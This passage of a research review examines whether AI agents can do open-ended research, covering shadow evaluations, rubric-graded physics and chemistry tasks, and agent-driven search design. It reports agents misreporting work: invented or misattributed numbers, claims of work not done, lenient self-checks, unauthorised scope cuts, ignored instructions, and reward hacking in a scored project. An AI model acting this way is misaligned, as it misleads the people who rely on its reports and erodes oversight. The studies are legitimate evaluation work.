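The result for design makes the models look somewhat better than they are, since some of Snyder's papers are decades old and methods have improved since. The comparison of questions is a hard test, because it sets the models' questions against the most successful ones of a long career. It is also hard to interpret, because Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. They suggest that models may not have learned what makes a question important, or that the quality of a question in political science may be too vague for anyone to pursue. But if the graders had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the time. Where a model did much worse, some of the graders must have shared a preference for Snyder's questions, even if it was weak or came mostly from the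 AI graders.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where models are weak. They gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science through 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Models often arrived at the same problems and motivations as people but rarely at the same methods, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in turning a direction into a concrete approach.

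Several differences between the studies could explain this. Most of the models in *IdeaTaste* were small or cheap, while SnyderBench included the strongest available. Matching what people later published is also an imperfect measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. The reviewers also thought the proposals that matched no human paper were the least likely to succeed, which is some evidence that these weren't overlooked opportunities.

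Zhong and colleagues' conclusion about directions also depends on someone assigning those directions. In one comparison, they sorted human papers and AI proposals about automated research by the task each addressed. The human papers covered 200 tasks. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 125 when each agent was given a topic but only 36 when the agents chose their own, so without assigned topics they missed most of the tasks that people in the field were working on.

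Models are also worse than people at judging other people's proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time, after discussing their differences and dropping the labels they were less sure of. Bisht and colleagues recommend improving models' judgement by training them on public reviews of papers and proposals. This would turn the reviewers' preferences into a target, and the 77% figure suggests that even a carefully prepared target would contain a good deal of disagreement.

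### Agents that choose their own questions

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an agent choose its own question and then carry out the study. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and had 12 hours to produce a paper. Its instructions named no field but suggested societal problems that it could study with open data.

To find a question, the agent listed recent technologies, looked for problems outside computer science that they might help with, and discarded questions whose answers followed from definitions or could not be checked against public data. It then scored the remaining candidates from 1 to 5 on seven criteria and chose the one with the highest total on five of them, including impact and novelty. These scores were in effect a metric, although they were only the agent's own opinions. A second model criticised the leading candidates, but its criticism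 never changed the agent's choice.

All five runs produced a complete paper. Together, the agents considered 77 candidates in nine fields, from disaster planning to cultural heritage, but their choices were much less varied. Four of the five studies used numerical summaries of satellite images, mostly from the AlphaEarth data set, and the last two used the same inventory of American wetlands. No run had access to the others. Fujimura attributes part of this convergence to the procedure, since few new technologies come with both public outputs and public data for checking them. One agent dropped its second-highest-scoring idea, about whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it could not access the software.

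This is a small example of the effect that Bisht and colleagues describe, since the instructions stated a preference for checkable questions. That preference also affected the content of the studies. One wetland study was meant to match wetlands that flood in similar ways, but it measured agreement with the inventory's categories instead of actual flooding.

The wording of the instructions may have mattered even more. During development, when the instructions set the field to computer science, agents often chose topics such as caching and document retrieval. In one of these runs, nearly half the candidates were about storage and compression, topics that resembled the limits on the agent's own computer. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about such problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the added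 sentence may not be the only cause, but a person was still largely choosing the area.

Two AI reviewers gave the papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the answer to be partly predictable from the study's design. The evidence is limited to five runs of one model, and no humans have reviewed the papers so far. In Fujimura's own assessment, such agents now need the most work on choosing questions that matter.

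### Replies to the narrowing argument

Anthropic suggested, in discussing the project of Wen and colleagues, that many cheap attempts can make up for a lack of research taste. This is plausible for ideas about a fixed question, where one score can rank them all. An agent that tried a hundred different questions would have no common scale for comparing the results.

The reply also depends on more attempts bringing more variety. In the hivemind experiment, using ten models instead of one added less than one distinct hypothesis on average. Zhong and colleagues made their populations of agents 4 to 17 times larger, but the match with human research levelled off far below the human level. Undirected agents in the weak-to-strong project likewise converged on a few methods.

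*Progress over Points* accepts that researchers will optimise metrics and argues for benchmarks whose objective is itself a scientific goal, so that anyone who sets a record also advances the field. Its example is the nanoGPT speedrun, with added checks against cheating. Agents working on it beat the previous record by three seconds and produced some new algorithmic ideas. Work on such a benchmark is more useful than work on puzzles with known answers.

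The proposal helps less with questions that nobody knows how to measure. *Progress over Points* calls its problems "open-ended yet measurable", but they are benchmarkable as this report uses the term. Someone must still decide which scientific objectives deserve a benchmark, and an objective that is easy to measure, such as training speed, is likely to get one before an explanation of emergent misalignment.

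A more hopeful reply is that automating measurable work could free people for everything else. Wen and colleagues say that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so time that researchers spend on well-specified problems comes at the expense of other work. If agents took over those problems, people could spend a larger share of their time on open-ended questions, even while the total output of research became more concentrated on measurable ones. (How much this would speed up research overall is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

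Whether researchers would use the time this way depends on their incentives. In Hao and colleagues' data, scientists who used AI published more, received more citations and led projects sooner, all reasons to do more of the same kind of work. Research teams that used AI also had fewer junior scientists, averaging 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams. The missing junior scientists may have moved to less measurable questions or may never have got a research position. The data measure papers and citations, not how scientists used any time that AI saved them.

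## What agents do with an open question and no score

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues released a test, revised in August, of how agents handle a research question that has no score. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent is given its question, so the method doesn't test whether it can choose problems, but it still has to decide which ideas to try, when to drop one and when it has an answer.

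The usual way to assess such work is to submit AI-written papers to a conference for anonymous review. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones, and that a reviewer with only a few hours may not find out whether a result is correct or new. Authors who have spent months on the same question can judge the work more closely. Their findings are also not yet online, so the agent cannot look them up.

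### The design

Kirgis and colleagues worked with two teams that had each submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Each team wrote out a research question from its paper without hinting at a promising approach, and helped set a budget it thought would be enough. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the OpenClaw scaffold. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, additional credit for graphics processors and a five-day deadline, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six days.

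In trial runs, agents tended to settle on an approach too early, so they were instructed not to start writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. Each agent could get criticism from the reviewing subagent described earlier and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

People intervened three times. They worked around a bug in the scaffold. They gave the agents a sixth day after the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewing subagent rated "weak reject". They also asked for a rewrite because the first versions were so hard to read.

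### The two questions

One question, from David Africa, Konstantinos Voudouris and their coauthors, was whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into traits, then measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights. A persona is a stable pattern of behaviour that affects how the model acts in new situations. The main alternative, activation steering, leaves the weights unchanged and alters the signals inside the network while it runs. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits can be adjusted independently, and a test of whether they affect some behaviour the agent had not trained for.

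The agent trained copies of a model towards five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It treated each resulting change in the weights as a direction:

dₜ = θₜ − θ₀

Here θ₀ and θₜ list the model's weights before and after training towards trait t. If traits are separate, repeated training towards one trait should give similar directions, and different traits should give directions with little in common. The agent reported both results. But changing the weights gave no better control than activation steering once steering had the same training budget. The agent also failed to produce any harmful behaviour in the models, so it could not show that the traits influenced such behaviour.

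The other question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and coauthors, concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Such a model reads labelled rows together with new, unlabelled ones and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without being trained for that task. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows differ from the labelled ones. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when this happens but ignores harmless changes, such as a column being rescaled. The detector could use the model's internal signals but not the new rows' true labels, and it had to exploit something particular to this kind of model.

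The agent tried six approaches and found no internal signal that did better than general-purpose methods. It then wrote a paper arguing that no useful signal of this kind exists, and proposed a simpler test that uses only the model's predictions. It also concluded in the paper that a detector cannot pick up a change in how the labels depend on the data if the data stay the same, which is unsurprising, since the unlabelled rows would look the same as before.

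### The grades

Africa and Nguyen, the lead authors' reviewers for the two papers, both recommended rejection.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Africa objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand, without a principle for choosing them. The main measure of a trait was also nearly circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then counted how many words in the model's answers came from a list of words typical of it, so the model could score well by picking up the vocabulary alone.

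Nguyen's main objection to the TabPFN paper was that it committed a "proof by example" fallacy, because the agent had tested a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work. The agent's simpler test closely resembled methods other researchers had already published. It did beat two existing detectors on artificial changes to the data, with an AUROC of 0.76. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a harmful change higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On real changes, its AUROC fell to 0.60.

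Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Africa also noted a finding about emergent misalignment that researchers would not have expected. Training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it behave badly more broadly. Nguyen praised the honest account of limitations in the TabPFN paper.

The agents needed no help with the engineering apart from the scaffold bug. They ran hundreds of experiments over several days, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the fault and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had expected worse. In a survey before the runs, nine of the eleven who answered the question thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. The collaborators predicted the papers' grades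 more accurately, giving a median probability of 30% that the graders would rate one at least a weak accept.

### Where the projects went wrong

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs and found five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, responded uncreatively to problems, failed to start again, used time and money poorly, and disregarded instructions.

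The agents showed poor judgement early. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods. After five hours, it had some basic positive results from the first and ignored the other two. The TabPFN agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Most of the tests behind these decisions used small, hand-picked or artificial data.

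Small experiments often miss real effects. If a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard 70% of its good ideas. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so weak tests eliminated the most interesting ideas first. The Personas agent, for example, set out to show that traits carry over to behaviour it had not trained for, but abandoned this as its main finding after one early test showed no effect.

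The agents then received much criticism but used it badly. Their reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the points that the human graders later made. One told the TabPFN agent that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not prove that nothing would work, which was almost exactly Nguyen's objection. But the reviews also included many minor points, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They answered fundamental objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa commented in a progress report that the hypotheses became narrower and duller each time the agent gave one up.

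These reviews were in effect a crude score. They told the agents that the papers were not good enough, but an agent cannot hill-climb on a verdict that stays at "reject" whatever it changes. It would have had to work out for itself which change mattered. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports. (A later section discusses how far anyone can rely on AI reviewers.)

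When an approach failed, the agents backtracked only on details. They repeated experiments and added checks, but neither started over. They could have started subagents with no memory of the failed work, and they routinely used subagents for other purposes. The TabPFN agent instead changed its goal from building a detector to arguing that nobody could build one. The Personas agent did try one new method late, spending nine hours of the extra day testing it on three graphics processors. When the method failed, the agent recorded the result and finished.

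Both agents also left most of their money unspent. The Personas agent used just over a third of its budget for model use and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their balances and were encouraged to spend the rest. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing what a person can do in an hour and don't realise how much more they could do themselves. The missing metric is probably not the cause, because GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, which automatically scores agents on how well they train small models. The testers had to tell it to continue each time.

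As the runs went on, the agents followed fewer of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules about exploration and later ignored them. Each had one paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to the scaffold's compression of earlier work to make room for new material, which can remove instructions that still apply. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also lists memory loss among the recurring failures in four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with a chain of six agents, three of which failed before producing a paper.

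### Honest negative results

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs or the code. Agents had cheated repeatedly in the scored weak-to-strong project, and seven of eleven survey respondents expected them to select or manipulate results here. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. An experiment with a second model seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had been told to check their work, and it caught each problem before it reached the final draft.

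In the one security lapse, an agent saved an access token (a kind of password) in its code repository. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, since it is an easy way to finish a paper. Kirgis and colleagues use the term only for a paper that misleads its reviewer into giving a high score, which neither paper did.

An agent with no score to raise may have less reason to cheat, but two runs are too few to show this. Other evidence is mixed. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), research agents shared a server for their papers, and 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory to take part publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) collected 135 papers from nine agents, and none met the conditions that scientists had set. Most also failed an integrity check.

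### A second model and scaffold

To test whether OpenClaw had caused the first attempt's problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, a program restarted it with a fresh review of its draft. The agent again produced a negative finding with no new contribution, and its experiments were again too small. One improvement over the first attempt was that it found and used a data set with a real change in distribution.

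It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way to the Opus agents, which ran small experiments when they could have paid for large ones. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, and the agent could no longer afford a proper large-scale test once it had chosen one. Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure of resource awareness. The rerun makes it less likely that the poor outcome was peculiar to one model or scaffold, but it is weaker evidence for a common cause because the agents made opposite spending mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues report no grade from Nguyen for this second paper.

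### Objections and disagreements

The evidence comes from two questions that each called for a new machine learning method. No person attempted them under the same conditions. The original papers took months and far more computing, so the grades don't show how well a human researcher would have done in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would only have produced longer papers with the same faults, because the agents did not use all the time they had and the graders criticized the choice of experiments rather than their number.

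The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. Scientists seem to favour work like their own. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their papers and preferred those that resembled their own. Africa remarked, in a side comment not meant for the review, that the agent had missed the point of the original paper. Africa and Nguyen also coauthored the shadow evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, who coauthored the TabPFN paper, belongs to the core team that ran it.

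This bias probably did not decide the outcome. The agents' first ideas resembled the graders' own, so a preference for familiar ideas would have helped the agents at that stage. The AI reviewers had no competing solution to defend, yet they made many of the same criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work, but they withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper was not yet public.

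The instructions also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent to present a few failed attempts as a general negative result. A test that let an agent stop and say what it had ruled out might have produced a more modest and more useful report.

Some critics blame the scaffold for the agents' failures. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and 5 in the Personas run, and each restart lost some of the agent's memory. Both runs showed the same kinds of failure despite this difference, so Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the bug mattered much. Cong Lu, a co-creator of the AI Scientist, said in Nature's news story *AI isn't ready to research itself* (2026) that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily solve some of the problems.

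A stricter scaffold could enforce a page limit or a minimum period of exploration, but it's less clear whether it could help an agent judge which criticism to take seriously. As described earlier, Wen and colleagues' agents did worse with a fixed workflow, even though they had a score. After the trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold. Based on a single run, it made sweeping changes, none of which seemed to address the main problems.

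The collaborators disagree about why the agents failed. Kirgis and colleagues describe a lack of creativity and judgement, while some of their coauthors see errors of reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent commits to an early conclusion and interprets everything afterwards in light of it. If lock-in is the cause, a fresh agent given the same data might do much better. When Li and colleagues erased a DeepSeek agent's memory, for example, it overtook its original run. If the agents lack ideas, a fresh one would probably reach the same point by a similar route. Nobody compared a fresh agent with the original in either of the two shadow evaluations.

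The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves to the point of runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected how the team designed the test and read the logs. For future evaluations, Kapoor and Narayanan hope to include "adversarial collaborators" in the core team, meaning researchers who expect a different result.

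### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team was seeking access to a version it could use. Kapoor told Nature in August that tests of better models were under way, but no results from them appear to be public as of early December 2026.

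Some evidence suggests that agents will improve. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and its literature reviews and writing were much worse than in the main runs. But the same five failures appeared in both, so the extra reasoning improved the papers more than the decisions behind them.

Two tests from Epoch AI, a research group, give indirect evidence about later models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one in a paper they had never seen. The paper's technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents seem to have lacked a good enough idea. A missing metric cannot explain the result, because the test gave them a measure of success.

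The other test used tasks from Epoch's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempts, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. Neither Epoch test is a shadow evaluation, because neither had a paper's authors grade an answer to their own open question.

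### A wide search under human direction

In a project at Nokia Bell Labs, people gave agents more direction and a score. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) had agents build a search system for telecom faults. When an engineer files a ticket about a fault, the system has to find an earlier document about the same problem. The agents could change how the system prepared the documents, which examples it learned from and how it trained.

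Min and colleagues call the task open-ended because so many designs are possible. By the definitions used here, it is benchmarkable, since a program scored every design by Recall@1, the share of searches whose first result is a correct document. Comparing it with the shadow evaluations still helps to show which failures persist when a metric is available.

| System | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| Standard keyword search | 0.072 |
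| Single model that people designed | 0.200 |
| Combination of several such models | 0.251 |
| Agents' best design | 0.343 |
| Nokia's best internal system | 0.380 |

The agents' best design was a single model that reached 90% of the internal system's Recall@1. The internal system does better partly because it combines several models, trains on extra generated data, and reorders the search results in a second step. Min and colleagues described all three techniques to some of the agents, but no agent tried any of them. The agents kept adjusting one model, often without looking at the data first. One agent, for example, raised the maximum document length from 256 tokens to 384 without checking how long the documents were.

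Even with a reliable score, the agents stayed close to their starting point, ignored useful advice, left computing power unused, and stopped early despite instructions to "never stop". The score did ensure that their small improvements added up to something valuable, whereas the small adjustments to the Personas paper only made it more cautious, and its grader would still reject it.

People did much of the work that kept the project going. Left alone, the agents mostly adjusted standard training settings, so Min and colleagues listed other parts of the design for them to explore. This broadened the search, but a single agent tended to switch between the listed options instead of inventing new ones. Agents also stalled or repeated experiments when they had to manage their own loop, so the researchers wrote a short script that kept restarting them until a person decided to end the run.

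Min and colleagues conclude that neither the choice of model nor the number of agents made much difference. Their results are less clear on the number of agents. All five single-agent runs beat all three team runs, including one in which the team ran 132 experiments, but the teams started from a smaller model for representing text, which may account for the gap.

The best run cost an estimated $150 to $200 in model use. The whole project took ten weeks, compared with about ten months for the human-designed systems. But the agents began with data, code, evaluation and baselines that people had already built, so Min and colleagues caution against treating the difference as the time agents would save on a project started from scratch.

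## Grading open research against conditions set by scientists

The graders in the shadow evaluations explained what was wrong with the agents' papers after reading them. Scientists can also write down in advance what a good paper would need, even for a question nobody has answered. For example, a physicist may not know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, but can still require a paper on the subject to use a realistic noise model and report only numbers that appear in experiment logs.

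A rubric made of such necessary conditions can partly replace a metric. It separates the papers that fail from those that may be good, but it does not rank all attempts as a metric does, and a paper could meet every condition and still be unimportant. Instead of giving the whole paper a mark, the grader answers many narrow questions, such as whether the experiments covered enough cases, and can look up most of the answers in the paper, the code or the logs.

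### The design of *Into the Unknown*

In October 2026, Welleck and colleagues used this approach to test nine agents on 15 research directions in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields. Ten scientists, mostly current or former researchers at US national laboratories, proposed the directions. Each started from one of their own papers and proposed a follow-up that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The follow-up also had to be worth publishing if done well. All the experiments run on computers, so an agent could do them by writing code.

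Some directions have a metric to improve. In one, the agent has to reconstruct a function from measurements faster than existing methods do. About half of the directions are exploratory. In one, the agent has to find where a theory of how laser beams exchange energy in a plasma stops matching detailed simulations. In another, it has to test a hypothesis about how the eye's colour channels affect the perception of large colour differences. In exploratory directions, the agent must work out which experiment would answer the question before it runs anything.

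Each scientist described the direction in two or three sentences and said what a successful paper would have to do. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a full task description and two rubrics, one for integrity and one specific to the direction. The scientists then corrected the drafts line by line, making 112 edits. Some edits made a condition more precise. For the measurement problem, improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions became, for the best outcome, a clear gain on at least four of the five, with no more than half the measurements the older methods used. Other edits relaxed a condition. One draft required every submission to prove a fundamental limit of a method for solving differential equations, and the scientist made this optional.

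A submission consists of a paper, its code and its logs, and it must pass three gates. For integrity, it must contain no fabrication or unverifiable claims. For completeness, it must include all the required material. The sufficiency gate covers the scientist's own conditions for success.

The agents could read all these conditions before they started. They also had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and either a 32-thread server or a machine with eight graphics processors. They had no deadline. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work, repeating this until the agent judged its submission complete or had gone through five rounds.

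GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with access to the files, graded every submission four times. A condition counted as met only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

### Results

None of the 135 submissions passed all three gates, and 114 failed on integrity. The table gives the share of conditions each agent met and the number of its 15 submissions that passed a gate.

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Direction-specific conditions met | Passed integrity | Passed integrity at a 90% threshold | Passed sufficiency at a 90% threshold |
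|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them.

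Only one submission, a paper by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed on integrity. Poor record-keeping explains much of this, since 128 submissions had missing or inadequate versions of required files or records, such as a time-stamped plan written before the main experiments. The plan shows that the agent did not choose its measure of success after seeing the results, but a submission without one may still contain good science.

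Scientific shortcomings were less common, with 83 submissions missing a target the scientist had set. The other 52 failed for different reasons, such as an incomplete protocol or a weak analysis. GPT-6 Astra had a large lead in integrity but not on these targets. It missed them on 9 of its 15 submissions, the same number as Claude Opus 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed them on 6. Newer models may be learning to report their work faithfully before they learn to do the research well.

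### How the agents fell short

The agents knew the conditions they had to meet, so the lack of a standard cannot explain why they stopped before meeting them. Welleck and colleagues examined the logs of 64 runs for three kinds of behaviour. In 58 runs, the agent was lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had not met a requirement but reported this instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it did less than the task required without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

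One run by Claude Fable 5 shows how a lenient check can persist. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script left out one setting. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and based the check on the script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 declared its paper verified from end to end after searching it for formatting errors and leftover placeholder text. It later found that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features the paper described.

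GPT-5.6 Sol reported its results more candidly but still gave up on the goal. It was designing a new way for a model to describe an atom's surroundings. Its method beat the baseline in one test but did worse than the baseline with the full data set and on all three additional materials. After trying many times to improve the method, the agent wrote a paper about these outcomes and checked that its records were in order. The TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluations similarly settled for a negative result, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a written list of the targets it was missing.

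Some analyses cover only 105 submissions by seven agents instead of all 135. The 64 audited runs are among these 105 and include none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the audit provides little evidence about two of the three best agents. All six runs without lenient self-checking came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the seven agents that ever passed on integrity. The researchers chose the three behaviours in advance and had Claude Opus 5 look for them first. Three researchers then checked each verdict by hand. They agreed at once on 156 of the 192 verdicts and settled the rest by discussion.

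Longer runs did not produce better submissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest median running time, at 19.5 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the released data, gives a median of 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra. To compare running time with quality, Welleck and colleagues used Somers' D, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if longer runs tend to meet more conditions. Between agents working on the same paper, D was −0.32 for the direction-specific conditions, largely because the slowest agents were also among the weakest.

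For the same agent working on different papers, D was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.14. Extra time may still help, because harder problems may both take longer and lead to lower scores, which could hide a benefit. The agents also decided when to stop, so the comparison can't show what they would have achieved if they had been made to continue.

### Exploratory and optimising directions

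If the lack of a metric were the agents' main difficulty, they should have done worse on the exploratory directions. The headline result doesn't show whether they did, because every submission failed. The list of audited runs allows a rough comparison between the five directions that Welleck and colleagues name as exploratory and the other ten, though a few of those may be exploratory too.

| Behaviour | Five exploratory directions (22 runs) | Other ten directions (42 runs) |
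|---|---|---|
| Lenient self-checking | 22 | 36 |
| Insufficient backtracking | 9 | 25 |
| Unauthorised reduction in scope | 7 | 14 |

Agents gave up on a stated objective in 41% of the exploratory runs and 60% of the others. This may be because a direction with a numerical target gives an agent more ways to fall short, whereas an exploratory question can have a negative answer. Lenient checking shows the opposite pattern, with GPT-5.6 Sol lenient in all four of its audited exploratory runs but only two of its other eight, perhaps because it is easier to be strict about a number than about an explanation. These counts are small, and the mix of agents differs between the two groups. They do not clearly show that exploratory work went worse overall, and agents had plenty of trouble even with a numerical target.

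### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Welleck and colleagues describe the 114 submissions that failed on integrity as not honest, yet the shadow evaluations found no significant reward hacking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues partly explain this apparent conflict. They went through all 540 gradings condition by condition and found that the failures were concentrated in conditions about whether the paper matched the work. Submissions almost never failed conditions designed to catch overt cheating, such as the use of hidden test data.

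They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, checking whether the agent's files contained a result that had the same value and measured what the paper said it measured. About four in five of the numbers without such a result did appear in the files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The rest had no source in the files. The agent may have invented them, or it may have computed them without saving them.

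An obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each number in its paper. This test accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, because they really were in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the files. A match could still be a coincidence, so the program repeats the comparison for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. It then calculates

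p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 11

and certifies a number only if p is at most 0.1 and the match exceeds a fixed minimum. Since 1/11 is about 0.09 and 2/11 is about 0.18, the real number has to match better than every decoy.

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program certified the number because the agent's files contained 0.87487, labeled as the same kind of entropy. In another paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files. The program did not certify this number because the best match was a configuration setting, and the human annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

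The program certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of those to be correctly sourced. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correctly sourced. An uncertified number is therefore worth checking, but the lack of certification is weak evidence that it is wrong. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the correctly sourced numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones as the program did.

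Whether a number was invented or misattributed matters more for the remedy than for the harm, since either error misleads a reader who relies on the number. A scaffold could prevent many misattributions by inserting each number directly from the run that produced it, but this would do little to stop deliberate deception. The labelled sample is small and covers only numbers, so it doesn't explain the 68 submissions that claimed work the agent had not done. Some of those may be closer to ordinary dishonesty.

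### Strict grading and the 90% threshold

A submission that fails one condition out of dozens counts as a failure, so the result of zero passes may partly reflect the strictness of the grading. If an agent meets each of n conditions with probability p, and the conditions are independent, it meets all of them with probability

P = pⁿ

Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 verdicts on integrity conditions across the 135 submissions, an average of 17.6 each. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of its conditions, so the formula gives a pass rate of 0.978^17.6 ≈ 0.68, or about 10 passes in 15 submissions. It actually had 11. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4%, which gives a pass rate of about 0.17, or two or three passes, and it actually had 4. A seven-point difference in the share of conditions met therefore becomes a large difference in passes. On a rubric with 20 conditions, an agent would have to meet each one about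 97% of the time to have an even chance of passing.

Welleck and colleagues also report the results with a threshold of 90%, which allows one failure on a rubric with 17 or 18 conditions. Six of the nine agents still had no submission that passed on integrity, so their failure doesn't depend on the strict rule. GPT-6 Astra passed on integrity with 13 submissions instead of 11. The lower threshold makes more difference at the last gate, where 12 of the 135 submissions met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success, compared with none under strict grading. Two of the 12 were by Claude Fable 5, which never passed on integrity even at the lower threshold, so a reader could not take the results of those two submissions at face value.

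The 90% threshold treats every condition as equally important, so a submission could pass despite misreporting its main result, while another could fail because two log files were missing. A rubric could instead require a paper to meet every condition on a short list and score well on a longer one. The scientists partly did this by making certain conditions optional.

### A judge that is also a contestant

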